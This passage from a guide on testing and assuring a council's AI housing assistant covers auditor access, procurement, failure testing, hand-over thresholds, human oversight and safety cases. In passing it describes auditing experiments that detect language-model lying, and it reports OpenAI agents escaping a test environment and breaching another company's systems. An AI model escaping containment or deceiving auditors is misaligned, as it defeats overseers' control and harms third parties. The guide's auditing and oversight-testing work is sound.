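- **Does the model treat two groups differently?** More queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
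- **Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input?** An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than a coin toss, however many queries it made. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, full access raised the average score to about 0.69.
- **Is a language model lying?** An auditor that could see one internal layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 transcripts. Without any internal layers, 3,000 transcripts gave only 0.90. With full access and the most data, the average was 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the auditor had not met in training.

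The first two experiments used tiny models with five inputs, and in the second, the researchers chose substitute responses that were hard to spot. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a housing assistant, and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access. The pattern still helps the council decide what to ask for. The council mainly wants to know how often replies are wrong, which concerns outputs, so it should negotiate for more test conversations before it asks for model internals.

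The council may not be able to tell from a test connection's outputs whether the supplier gives testers the same assistant that residents get. Once the pilot starts, the council can send 50 of the test questions through the public website from an ordinary home connection and compare the two sets of answers.

### Testing a purchased system

Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, as techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* notes, so the purchase is one of their best chances to demand evidence. *Artificial Intelligence* (Murray, 2026), a British minister's written answer to Parliament, reports that government contracts include baseline security requirements and that the government was still considering how to support assurance of specific products. Security clauses don't show whether an assistant gives the right deadline, so the council has to write its own terms.

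Before signing, it should ask the supplier for:

1. A test report that identifies the exact version, instructions and settings.
2. A random sample of test cases, which the council selects, with the full replies and every failure.
3. The scoring rules, with evidence that the grader agrees with people who know the subject.
4. The names of the testers, who paid them, and any limits on what they could examine or publish.
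5. A list of known faults and of anything that nobody tested.

A supplier may reasonably want to keep its test questions secret. In that case, the council can ask to watch while the supplier runs a random sample.

The council should then re-run some of the supplier's tests itself. If the supplier reports that 2% of replies were wrong, 100 randomly chosen cases should produce about two wrong replies. If that figure is right, the chance of getting six or more is below 2%, so six would be a good reason to ask the supplier for an explanation before going further. If the re-run agrees with the report, the council can accept the supplier's results on general matters such as hateful language. It still has to run its own tests of everything that depends on its policy pages, settings or staff, including search, filters and hand-overs.

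The contract should include these terms:

- The council, and any tester it appoints, may test the system before and after launch and publish the results.
- Testers receive every kind of access in the table above, on the same version that residents use.
- The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions or filters, and keeps the old version available for comparison.
- If the system fails an agreed threshold, the supplier fixes it and pays for the retest.
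- The supplier obtains matching rights from the companies it depends on.

The other terms may be of little use without the last one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners supplied training data and models. The audit looked at how this dependence limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

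### Payment, accreditation and secrecy

One objection to outside testing is that the audited organisation usually pays the auditor. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), an earlier British government report, borrows a three-party model from accounting: the party responsible for the system, the practitioner who assesses it and the user who relies on the conclusion. If the supplier commissions the test, the responsible party is paying for its own assessment. If the council's project team commissions it, the conflict is smaller but remains, because the team wants to launch and residents rely on the result.

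Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and imposing a cooling-off period on people who move between industry and auditing. Their two highest levels of assurance have stricter independence rules, and the third level requires somebody other than the audited company to pay. For the council, it would be enough for its audit committee to choose the firm, agree a fixed fee in advance and receive the full report at the same time as the project team. The firm might still hope for more work, so the council could use a different one next time.

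Buyers also have trouble telling a good tester from a bad one. The UK government admits that the quality of assurance services is unclear, and cites a report that found as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could result in harm. The government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It decided to start with the profession, because technical standards are still developing and certifying a process too early might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. A consortium launched in June 2026 for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the British professional body for IT, leads the work on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need. A council choosing a testing firm in December 2026 will have to do so before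 all of that work is finished.

Most existing accreditation doesn't cover testing an application. In November 2025, BSI, the British standards body, became the first organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2025). That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certified supplier may still sell an assistant that gets deadlines wrong. In August, PECB received the first UKAS accreditation for certifying the people who implement and audit AI systems (PECB, 2026). BSI's temporary Dutch accreditation of March 2026 does cover systems themselves, but only biometric ones under the EU AI Act (BSI, 2026).

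Two newer schemes are closer to what the council needs. CREST, a cybersecurity non-profit, now accredits firms that test the security of generative AI. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST's standard covers data sources, search and connected tools as well as the model. Such testing would suit the council's fifth risk, tricks and disclosure, but not the risk of wrong advice about eligibility.

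Singapore accredits firms to test AI applications for safety and reliability. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five, all of which had been testers in the pilot. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* assesses a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity, and charges no fee. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers only specified kinds of testing. It does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and the buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk. Firms are also expected to commit to doing business in Singapore, so the scheme may not help a British council find a local firm. The council can still ask any firm for the same evidence.

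Accreditation also doesn't ensure that two testers would reach the same verdict. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot wanted standards that would make verdicts consistent. The council can try a firm out by giving it 20 replies that senior housing officers have already marked and comparing the firm's verdicts with theirs.

Organisations can reasonably control how testers see sensitive material, but confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse access altogether. Testers can work on the organisation's premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, or publish a summary while the organisation keeps the full report. Too many restrictions can leave an outside review with little value. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Three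 researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

Some testing firms in the pilot were reluctant to reveal their methods. The council should insist on receiving the cases, replies and scoring rules from any test it pays for, so that it can check the verdict and repeat the test.

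Involving experts and residents can also become a formality. A team may hold one workshop after it has settled the design, then change nothing. Published audit methods don't guarantee meaningful involvement either. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 papers on system-level audits. Domain experts had a role in 44.8% of them and end users in 39.7%, but about two-thirds of the papers proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. The papers also often left unclear who led the audit and who was accountable for its result.

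The council can guard against this by involving people before it fixes the requirements, paying them for their time, and recording what each person suggested and what changed. If ten residents attend two sessions and none of the test cases comes from them, the consultation was probably shallow. Experts also need enough time. The AI Verify Foundation found that organisations accept that experts should be involved early but underestimate how much work this takes, from choosing risks to interpreting results.

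### Who should test the council's assistant

The council doesn't need an accredited body, because its assistant cannot decide a claim and no British scheme yet covers the accuracy of such a system. A colleague from another department wouldn't be enough, though, since a missed emergency could cost somebody their home or their life. The council should combine several people, each with a defined job:

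| Who | Job | When |
|---|---|---|
| An internal auditor | Leads the testing, holds the reserve questions and reports to the audit committee | From the start |
| An adviser from a housing charity and a domestic abuse worker | Write emergency cases and check the expected replies | Before the team fixes the requirements |
| Ten paid residents, some of whom write in a second language or have been homeless | Describe what they would ask and what they would do with the answer | Before the team fixes the requirements |
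| Ten other residents | Use the assistant without instructions | On the staging copy |
| Two housing officers from a neighbouring council | Re-mark every harmful failure and 100 randomly chosen passes | After the final test |
| A paid testing firm | Tests emergencies and deliberate tricks on the frozen version | Before the pilot |

The firm could take over the 25 hours set aside for emergencies and the five for tricks, for about £3,000 at the invented rate. The neighbouring officers would need a copy of the policy pages because some of the rules are local. Their unfamiliarity with those rules is partly an advantage, since they will notice ambiguities that the council's own officers no longer see. If they find three harmful replies among the 100 passes, the council should have all the replies marked again, because a true rate of 0.5% would produce that many less than 2% of the time.

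The people on this list will sometimes disagree. For example, the charity's adviser may think that a policy page gives residents 28 days to challenge a decision, while the senior housing officer thinks it gives 21. The council's lawyers should settle this, not the project team or the testing firm. The housing team should then rewrite the page, and the case should stay out of the final test until they have.

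## Testing that the system fails safely

The council's assistant will sometimes fail, however well people test it. A failure is safe if somebody detects it, it does limited harm and people can still carry on. The council has to test for this separately, because an assistant can answer hundreds of ordinary questions correctly while its hand-overs go to an inbox that nobody reads.

### Choosing the safe state

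The safe state is the condition a system should fall back to when it can't do its job properly. Which state is safe depends on what people will do once the system stops helping them.

| Deployment | Safe state | When that state is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A search assistant for an organisation's own staff | Decline to answer and link to the documents | Seldom, since staff can look up the answer |
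| The council's assistant | Hand over to an officer, or show the telephone and emergency numbers | Nobody is on duty, or the queue is full |
| A system that calculates benefit payments | Return to the manual process | Too few staff remember the process, so payments arrive late |
| An agent that changes records | Stop, then finish or undo the open action | It stops between two steps that belong together |
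| A driverless car | Pull over and park | It stops in a junction or a moving lane |

Stopping is usually the simplest safe state to build, but it can make things worse. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately.

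Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the San Francisco outage, however, it had to pause the service, direct its cars to pull over and park, and bring them back to depots in waves. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the computer engineer Philip Koopman, who wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

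The council could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Under its operating limits, the assistant stops and shows the telephone number whenever it can't reach the policy pages. If that happened on the morning of a rent letter, up to 300 people an hour would turn to a desk where two officers can help ten an hour. A better safe state would be a fixed page with the main deadlines, the emergency number and a form for requesting a call back.

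### Causing each failure on purpose

The council can work through its possible failures as follows:

1. List the ways the system can fail, taking each component, connection and operating limit in turn.
2. For each failure, write down what would reveal it and how quickly.
3. Write down what the system should do next and what the resident should see.
4. Name whoever takes over, including at night and on public holidays.
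5. Cause the failure on the staging copy and compare what happens with the plan.
6. Repair the fault, then check that the service recovers and that no conversation has disappeared.

Part of the council's list might look like this:

| Failure | What reveals it | What happens next | Who takes over | How to cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or out-of-date page | An hourly script compares the pages with the housing team's list | The assistant hands over questions on that topic | A housing officer | Delete one page and replace another with last year's version |
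| Failed connection | No page arrives within five seconds | The assistant shows the fixed page | The telephone desk; the supplier's engineer | Cut the connection, slow it down, then return an empty page |
| Question outside the operating limits | A topic check before the assistant replies | The assistant refuses or hands over | An officer, if the resident needs one | Ask about parking fines, or another council's rules |
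| Overload | More than ten residents are waiting | Emergencies go first; others get a time for a call back | Staff from another desk | Replay the busiest hour with two officers on duty |
| Wrong but confident answer | An officer reads a random sample of replies | The team blocks the topic and contacts residents where it can | A senior housing officer | Put a wrong income limit in the instructions, then on a policy page |
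| Half-finished action, if the assistant later submits applications | A script compares completed steps with the full list | The system finishes or undoes the action and tells the resident which | An officer with access to applications | Stop the software after each step |

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this kind of work failure path testing. Testers simulate conditions such as invalid inputs, slow networks, exhausted memory and failed databases. They check the error messages, logs and recovery, and whether the system degrades gracefully, losing some functions but keeping the rest. The guidebook covers military machines that act physically and excludes software that only advises people, but a housing assistant can have the same software faults.

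A complete break in a connection is often easier to handle than a partial one. If a request for a policy page returns nothing, the software reports an error, but if it returns a page that reads "Service temporarily unavailable", the assistant may treat that text as the policy and fill the gaps from what the model learned in training. Testers should try slow, empty and garbled responses as well as a full disconnection.

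Testers should also cause two problems at once, because the operating limits can conflict. When the policy pages are down, one limit requires the assistant to stop answering. If a resident then writes that a partner has become violent, another requires it to give the emergency number immediately. The council has to give the emergency rule priority, since the assistant doesn't need the policy pages to provide that number.

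A wrong but confident answer is the hardest failure to detect because nothing in the system has broken. One defence is runtime assurance, the Department of Defense's term for a layer of fixed rules around the system that can intervene and guide it to a fail-safe condition. The council could use a script that blocks any reply containing an amount that isn't on the retrieved page. The script would catch a wrong income limit that came from the instructions, but not one on the policy page itself. An officer who reads 50 random replies a week has only about a 40% chance each week of seeing a fault that affects 1% of conversations, so the housing team also needs a second person to check every page before publication.

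Once a system can change things, stopping partway through a task can cause problems. Suppose the assistant creates an application, attaches the documents and emails a confirmation. If it stops after creating the application, a retry could create a duplicate. If it stops after sending the email and the application is then deleted, the resident will still believe that the council has it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this as a problem of external impact, where restoring the system does not undo its effects elsewhere, and suggests measuring the effects that remain and their cost. A tester should check the mail server as well as the database after every interruption.

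The Department of Defense recommends automating these tests where possible and repeating them after each code change. It also acknowledges that it is hard to map every failure path in a complex system. The council should start by testing for the failures that would hurt residents most, then add any new ones found in the pilot.

### Choosing when to hand over

Some hand-overs follow fixed triggers, such as a mention of bailiffs. The assistant can also hand over whenever it is uncertain, which requires a certainty score. One way to get this score is to run each question five times and measure how well the answers agree.

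Suppose the assistant would get 60 of 1,000 test questions wrong if it answered them all. Instead, it hands over the 200 it is least certain about, including 42 it would have got wrong. Of the 800 it still answers, 18 are wrong, or 2.3%. The other 158 hand-overs are unnecessary, because the assistant would have answered those questions correctly. With one question per conversation, 20,000 conversations a month would produce 4,000 hand-overs.

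The council can move the cut-off in either direction (the other rows are invented too):

| Handed over per 1,000 | Errors removed | Wrong answers left | Error rate among answers given | Needless hand-overs | Hand-overs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 6.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 18 | 42 | 4.4% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 3.3% | 70 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 42 | 18 | 2.3% | 158 | 4,000 |
| 300 | 48 | 12 | 1.7% | 252 | 6,000 |
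| 400 | 52 | 8 | 1.3% | 348 | 8,000 |

As the number of hand-overs rises, removing each further error requires more needless ones. The first 50 hand-overs include fewer than two needless ones for every error removed. Increasing hand-overs from 200 to 300 removes only six more errors and adds 94 needless hand-overs, or nearly 16 per error.

The table also shows whether the certainty score works. If the assistant picked 200 questions at random, they would contain about 12 errors, and the error rate among the rest would stay at 6%. Using the score catches 42 errors, so it is clearly useful. If it caught only 15, it would create almost as much work for hardly any benefit, and the council would need a better signal.

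At 12 minutes each, 4,000 hand-overs a month take 800 hours. Two officers on duty from 9 to 5 on weekdays have about 350 hours a month between them, enough for roughly 1,700 hand-overs. The council would have to either put five officers on duty, or hand over fewer than 90 questions per 1,000 and accept an error rate above 3.3%. If residents' questions were spread evenly over the week, three-quarters of the hand-overs would also arrive when no officer was working.

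The right cut-off also depends on how harmful the remaining errors are. The council's limit of 0.5% allows fewer than five harmful answers per 1,000 conversations, so 18 wrong answers are acceptable only if most of them are harmless. A separate cut-off for each topic makes sense, so that the system hands over readily on questions about deadlines and rarely on questions about which office to visit. The team should choose the cut-offs on one set of questions and confirm them on another.

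Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 20,000 conversations a month, that would mean 1,920 extra reviews. When the council compares suppliers, it should ask how many hand-overs each system needs to reach the same error rate.

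### Measuring readiness

Before launch, the Cross-Government Testing Community expects a system to pass an operational acceptance test, which checks that the safeguards and procedures around it are ready for live use. These include a manual override, an emergency stop, a fallback to manual work and a way to reverse decisions. The team should also be able to measure how they perform:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
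|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of the AI's decisions that staff override | A low rate can mean good decisions, or staff who approve everything |
| Mean time to shutdown | Time from starting a shutdown until the system is fully off | The clock starts only after somebody has noticed the fault and decided to act |
| Undo request rate | Share of the AI's decisions that somebody reverses | It leaves out people who don't know they can object or have given up |

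The Community warns that high override and undo rates may indicate poor performance or a lack of trust. Low rates need just as much attention. Suppose officers approve or change replies that the assistant has drafted, and testers deliberately put errors in 5% of the drafts. If the officers override only 2% of all drafts, they have missed at least three in five of the faulty ones, even though a 2% override rate looks good.

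Suppose a wrong income limit goes live at midnight. An officer notices it at 9 am, and the only manager who can authorise a shutdown returns the call at 11 am. The supplier then switches the assistant off in 30 seconds. That is the official shutdown time, but the fault has been live for 11 hours and about 300 conversations. The council should time the whole sequence in unannounced drills and report the slowest time as well as the average. It should also authorise the officer on duty to stop the assistant without waiting for a manager.

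The Community defines the undo request rate as the share of decisions that are reversed, so the name is confusing. If people challenge 100 of 10,000 decisions and staff reverse five, the undo request rate is 0.05%, while the share of decisions challenged is 1%. A team should report both numbers, because a large gap between them may mean that staff dismiss valid complaints. The council's assistant makes no decisions, so the nearest equivalent is the share of its answers that the council later corrects.

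### Testing the human backstop

The hand-over table assumes that officers answer all 200 difficult questions correctly. But if they see the assistant's draft reply, they may approve it without checking.

In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people without medical training were poor at telling the models' correct suggestions from the wrong ones. Professionals also make mistakes when they check automated advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes older studies in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), UK Cabinet Office guidance from Government Communications, cites research on judges who reviewed algorithmic bail recommendations, in which 90% of the judges' overrides increased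 bias.

None of these studies shows what share of errors a housing officer would catch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. The council therefore has to measure what share of errors its own officers catch.

A test of human oversight should first check that reviewers have relevant expertise, enough time and the authority to challenge the system, all of which Government Communications considers necessary for effective oversight. Its toolkit describes an imaginary recruiter, Sarah, who has to check an AI's scores for job applicants but changes nothing because the scores and the reasons given for them seem plausible. The toolkit sorts such behavioural and organisational risks into six categories: poor quality assurance, use of a tool for the wrong task, people's reactions to AI, disrupted work,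 ethics, and overreliance on technology. Government Communications listed over 100 possible risks for Assist, the government's own writing tool, and gave priority to 33.

In one of their examples, an employee called Marco loses his easy tasks to AI and becomes exhausted because only demanding work is left. Hand-overs could tire the officers in the same way if the assistant keeps the simple questions and passes on the hardest fifth, and they might check less carefully by the afternoon. The council should test the officers on full shifts.

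A suitable test would mix 400 invented enquiries into officers' ordinary work over two weeks, with a wrong draft attached to 40 of them. The officers would know about the test but not which enquiries were part of it. Suppose they correct 28 of the 40 wrong drafts, or 70%. With so few errors, the 95% interval is wide, at about 55% to 82%. In the hand-over example, a 70% catch rate would let about 13 of the 42 errors reach residents, so roughly 31 of every 1,000 residents would get a wrong answer instead of 18. The test should also count how often officers change a correct draft into a wrong one.

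More time for each check may help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model as the reviewer, giving it 25 faulty drafts about company accounts at each limit on lookups. The model caught none of the faults with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment did not involve people, but the council could usefully copy its design by having officers spend two, five or 12 minutes on each draft.

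The council could also hide the draft until the officer has written down the main points of an answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people overrelied on an AI less when the interface made them think before accepting its output. They rated these interfaces less favourably than easier ones, so staff may look for ways around the extra step. The council could limit it to answers about deadlines and eligibility, where a mistake would do the most harm.

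Officers should also check some of the answers that the assistant doesn't hand over. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of food benefit payments in the United States. If reviewers correct 60% of the real errors the AI flags, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target. If they correct all of them, only 21 do. Combining the AI with ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raises those numbers to 24 and 27. The study assumes these correction rates rather than measuring them, but it shows that better checking of flagged cases can't make up for errors that nobody flags.

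A backstop can also get worse over time. The Cross-Government Testing Community warns that staff may lose the skills they need to check an AI's outputs or take over during an outage. The council could switch the assistant off for one announced day every three months and compare the officers' speed and accuracy with their results before launch. The drill would also reveal problems such as an outdated telephone script.

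### A good average and one dangerous condition

A system can have an excellent overall record and still fail unsafely in one particular condition. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

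Over the same year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The filing attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo then stopped freeway driving, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July.

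The fix did not prevent further incidents. Three cars later entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving and called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

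The crash figures and the suspension are compatible. If roadworks made up 0.1% of all miles and cars crashed there ten times as often as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would be only 0.9% higher than if roadworks were as safe as other roads. A car that drives through roadworks without hitting anybody doesn't appear in the crash figures, even if workers had to jump out of the way.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out its operating limits, which include freeways at all hours but exclude driverless operation in widespread snow or ice. Waymo has designed its cars to be able to reach a safe state, or "minimal risk condition", if they meet conditions outside these limits. This fallback can only help if the car recognises that something is wrong, so testers have to check the detection as well.

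The suspension was a reasonable safe state. Waymo stopped driving in the conditions where its cars kept failing and continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where the evidence against the cars was much weaker. The council should be able to withdraw the assistant from one topic, such as shared tenancies, in the same way. Before the assistant answers questions on that topic again, it should pass a test made up of new ones, including some about situations unlike those that exposed the fault.

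## Turning test results into an assurance case and a decision

By the end of its pilot, the council has a file containing 1,549 graded replies to real enquiries, records of 100 staged emergencies and 1,000 pilot conversations, the testing firm's report, and notes from several drills. (All the results in this section are invented.) A councillor asks whether residents can safely use the assistant at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The answer may be in the file, but nobody has worked out which results are relevant, whether they are sufficient, or what assumptions they depend on.

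The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. So far the council has mostly measured. An assurance case covers evaluating and communicating. It is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and to its known weaknesses. The best-known kind is the safety case, which the British nuclear industry adopted in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that regulators began to set goals and left operators to argue how they had met them, because fixed rules would lag behind the technology.

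Good test results are only part of such an argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash during testing. The council's case should therefore cover both test scores and design decisions, such as showing every resident the emergency number.

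### From a result to a claim

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of an argument like this in the 1950s. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, every notation for safety arguments builds on his model. Applied to the council's most important result, it looks like this:

| Part | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant gives harmful wrong answers in under 0.5% of conversations |
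| Data | Two harmful replies to 1,549 real enquiries |
| Warrant: why the data support the claim | The council drew the enquiries at random, and two failures in 1,549 put the rate below about 0.41% |
| Backing: why to accept the warrant | An officer who tried to tell the test enquiries from pilot messages sorted only 52 of 100 correctly |
| Qualifier: how certain the claim is | 95% confidence |
| Rebuttal: when the claim would not hold | People who write at night may ask different things |

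Teams often leave out the argument that links their evidence to their claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI safety case that attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks. Without that argument, a reader can't judge whether the evidence is relevant.

The council could also argue that the assistant is no worse than a baseline, such as the telephone desk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this as one type of argument used in AI safety cases. The argument is weak if the baseline performs badly. If the telephone desk gave harmful answers to 1.2% of callers, an assistant with a rate of 1% would pass the comparison but still fail to meet the council's limit.

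### The council's case

In Hawkins's insulin pump example, the top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Hawkins then defines each term. "Infusion pump" means the device as shipped to wholesalers, "adequately safe" refers to a written standard for reducing risk, and "routine use" means use according to the user's guide. Finally, Hawkins divides the argument into one claim for each hazard, such as a dose that leaves the patient's blood sugar too low.

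The council's top claim is: *the assistant is acceptably safe for residents to use on the council's website, at any hour, for questions about its housing support*. "The assistant" means the frozen version that the council tested, with its instructions, filters and 140 policy pages. "Acceptably safe" means that it meets every limit the council fixed before testing. The six operating limits define which questions it should answer. Beneath the top claim are six others:

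| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful wrong answers stay under 0.5% | Two in 1,549 enquiries; one in 1,000 pilot conversations | Officers recognise a harmful answer when they read one | The pilot ran only in office hours |
| The assistant recognises emergencies | None missed in 100 staged cases | Real residents use similar words | It could still miss up to about 3% |
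| People writing in a second language get safe answers | No harmful reply to 150 of their enquiries, so under 2% | The 150 are typical of the group | Smaller groups have too few cases to judge |
| Anyone the assistant can't help reaches a person in time | 100 test hand-overs in office hours; 40 requests for a call back out of hours | Two officers are always on duty in office hours | **The evidence does not support the claim** |
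| Tricks don't make it promise support | The testing firm's 300 attempts, none successful | New tricks resemble old ones | Attackers have more time than the firm had |
| When it breaks, staff notice and residents can carry on | Staff caused each listed failure on the staging copy | The copy matches the live system | Only a few failures in combination |

Hawkins recommends keeping arguments about risk apart from arguments about confidence in the evidence. When a case mixes the two, readers have trouble finding the argument about risk. The officers' experience, for example, is a reason to trust their grading, but it doesn't itself protect residents, so it belongs in an appendix that the relevant claim refers to.

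### A claim that the evidence does not support

In office hours, all 100 test hand-overs reached an officer promptly with the full conversation. On evenings and weekends the assistant can only take call-back requests, and the council had required officers to answer 95% of these by noon on the next working day. Testers left 40 requests without warning the desk. Officers answered 29 of them (about 73%) in time. Most of the other 11 came from one weekend and were below Monday's rent emails.

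The claim covers any hour, but all 11 cases that officers failed to deal with in time happened out of hours. A resident who asks for help on Saturday about a deadline on Monday has roughly one chance in four of hearing nothing until it is too late. Someone on the project team will probably add the two results together, which would hide this risk. Officers dealt with 129 of 140 cases in time overall, or 92%, which looks like a near miss.

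The council can change the service, for instance by adding a weekend rota, and run a new drill. It can also narrow the top claim to 9 to 5 on weekdays, the hours for which it has good evidence. It should not redefine "in time" as "within three working days", because that would make the claim true without changing anything for the resident.

Narrowing the claim creates new work, because the assistant now has to stop at five o'clock and be replaced by a fixed page with the main deadlines and the emergency number. The case needs evidence that this happens every day, and that residents who are using the assistant at 4.59 don't lose their conversations.

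### AMLAS and the whole-system argument

The council's case is simple enough to build from scratch, but engineers with more complicated systems usually follow an established method. Several of the most detailed methods for AI come from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages. The stages run alongside development, and each ends with a written argument based on a reusable pattern. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

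AMLAS focuses on components that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples before deployment, so it fits the council's rented language model poorly. It would suit a small classifier that the council trained to recognise emergencies:

| Stage | What AMLAS requires | The emergency classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet, allowing for other safeguards and people | Flag residents in immediate danger; a keyword list and the displayed number offer some backup |
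| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and have experts or a simulation check them | Miss at most 2% of emergencies, even when the message is misspelt |
| 3. Data | Specify relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, then build separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Include relatives' messages and ones with no obvious keywords |
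| 4. Learning | Build and test the model, and justify its type, its settings and the development process | Record why the team chose this model and this cut-off |
| 5. Verification | Check every requirement at least once, independently of the developers and on data they have not seen | The internal auditor runs a hidden set of messages |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component inside the system, monitor the assumptions, and make sure that the system can tolerate predictable errors | Send flagged messages through the real queue at the busiest hour |

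Careful labelling at the data stage can make a large difference. The guidance cites a study of eye images in which a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists discussed their disagreements about a label instead of settling it by majority vote. The council's officers should likewise discuss a message that only one of them considers an emergency.

Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a component can meet a single performance measure and still behave in unintended ways. One of their examples is a real system that sorts patients with retinal disease into four levels of urgency. Its evaluators counted each kind of mistake separately and gave the same cases to eight specialists. The model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown that the model made this particularly dangerous error less often than that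 specialist. But specialists vary, so comparing the model with one of them can't settle whether it is good enough.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian-recognition component of SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence for this one component. SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator under very narrow operating limits. The case therefore shows that a team can complete every stage of AMLAS, but it doesn't establish that a car using SMIRK would be safe on a public road.

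AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole system as given. Habli and colleagues' later work, the BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), puts it inside a larger case with four parts:

- **Ethics.** The organisation justifies trade-offs between safety and other values, such as privacy, and shows that the people affected or their representatives understand and accept them.
- **The system.** It identifies the hazards of the whole deployment and gives evidence that controls such as backups, monitoring and human oversight are suitable.
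- **Models trained for one purpose.** AMLAS supplies this part.
- **General-purpose models.** Evaluations, independent audits and red teaming provide evidence about dangerous capabilities and the guardrails against them.

The council can ask its supplier for most of the last part, but it has to write the first two itself because the supplier doesn't know what happens to a call-back request on a Monday morning. Habli and colleagues expect more detail where a system is more critical, novel or uncertain. For the council's assistant, five or six pages and an index to the evidence should be enough.

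### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When the case justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The evidence supports every claim across the whole deployment context | All six claims hold, day and night |
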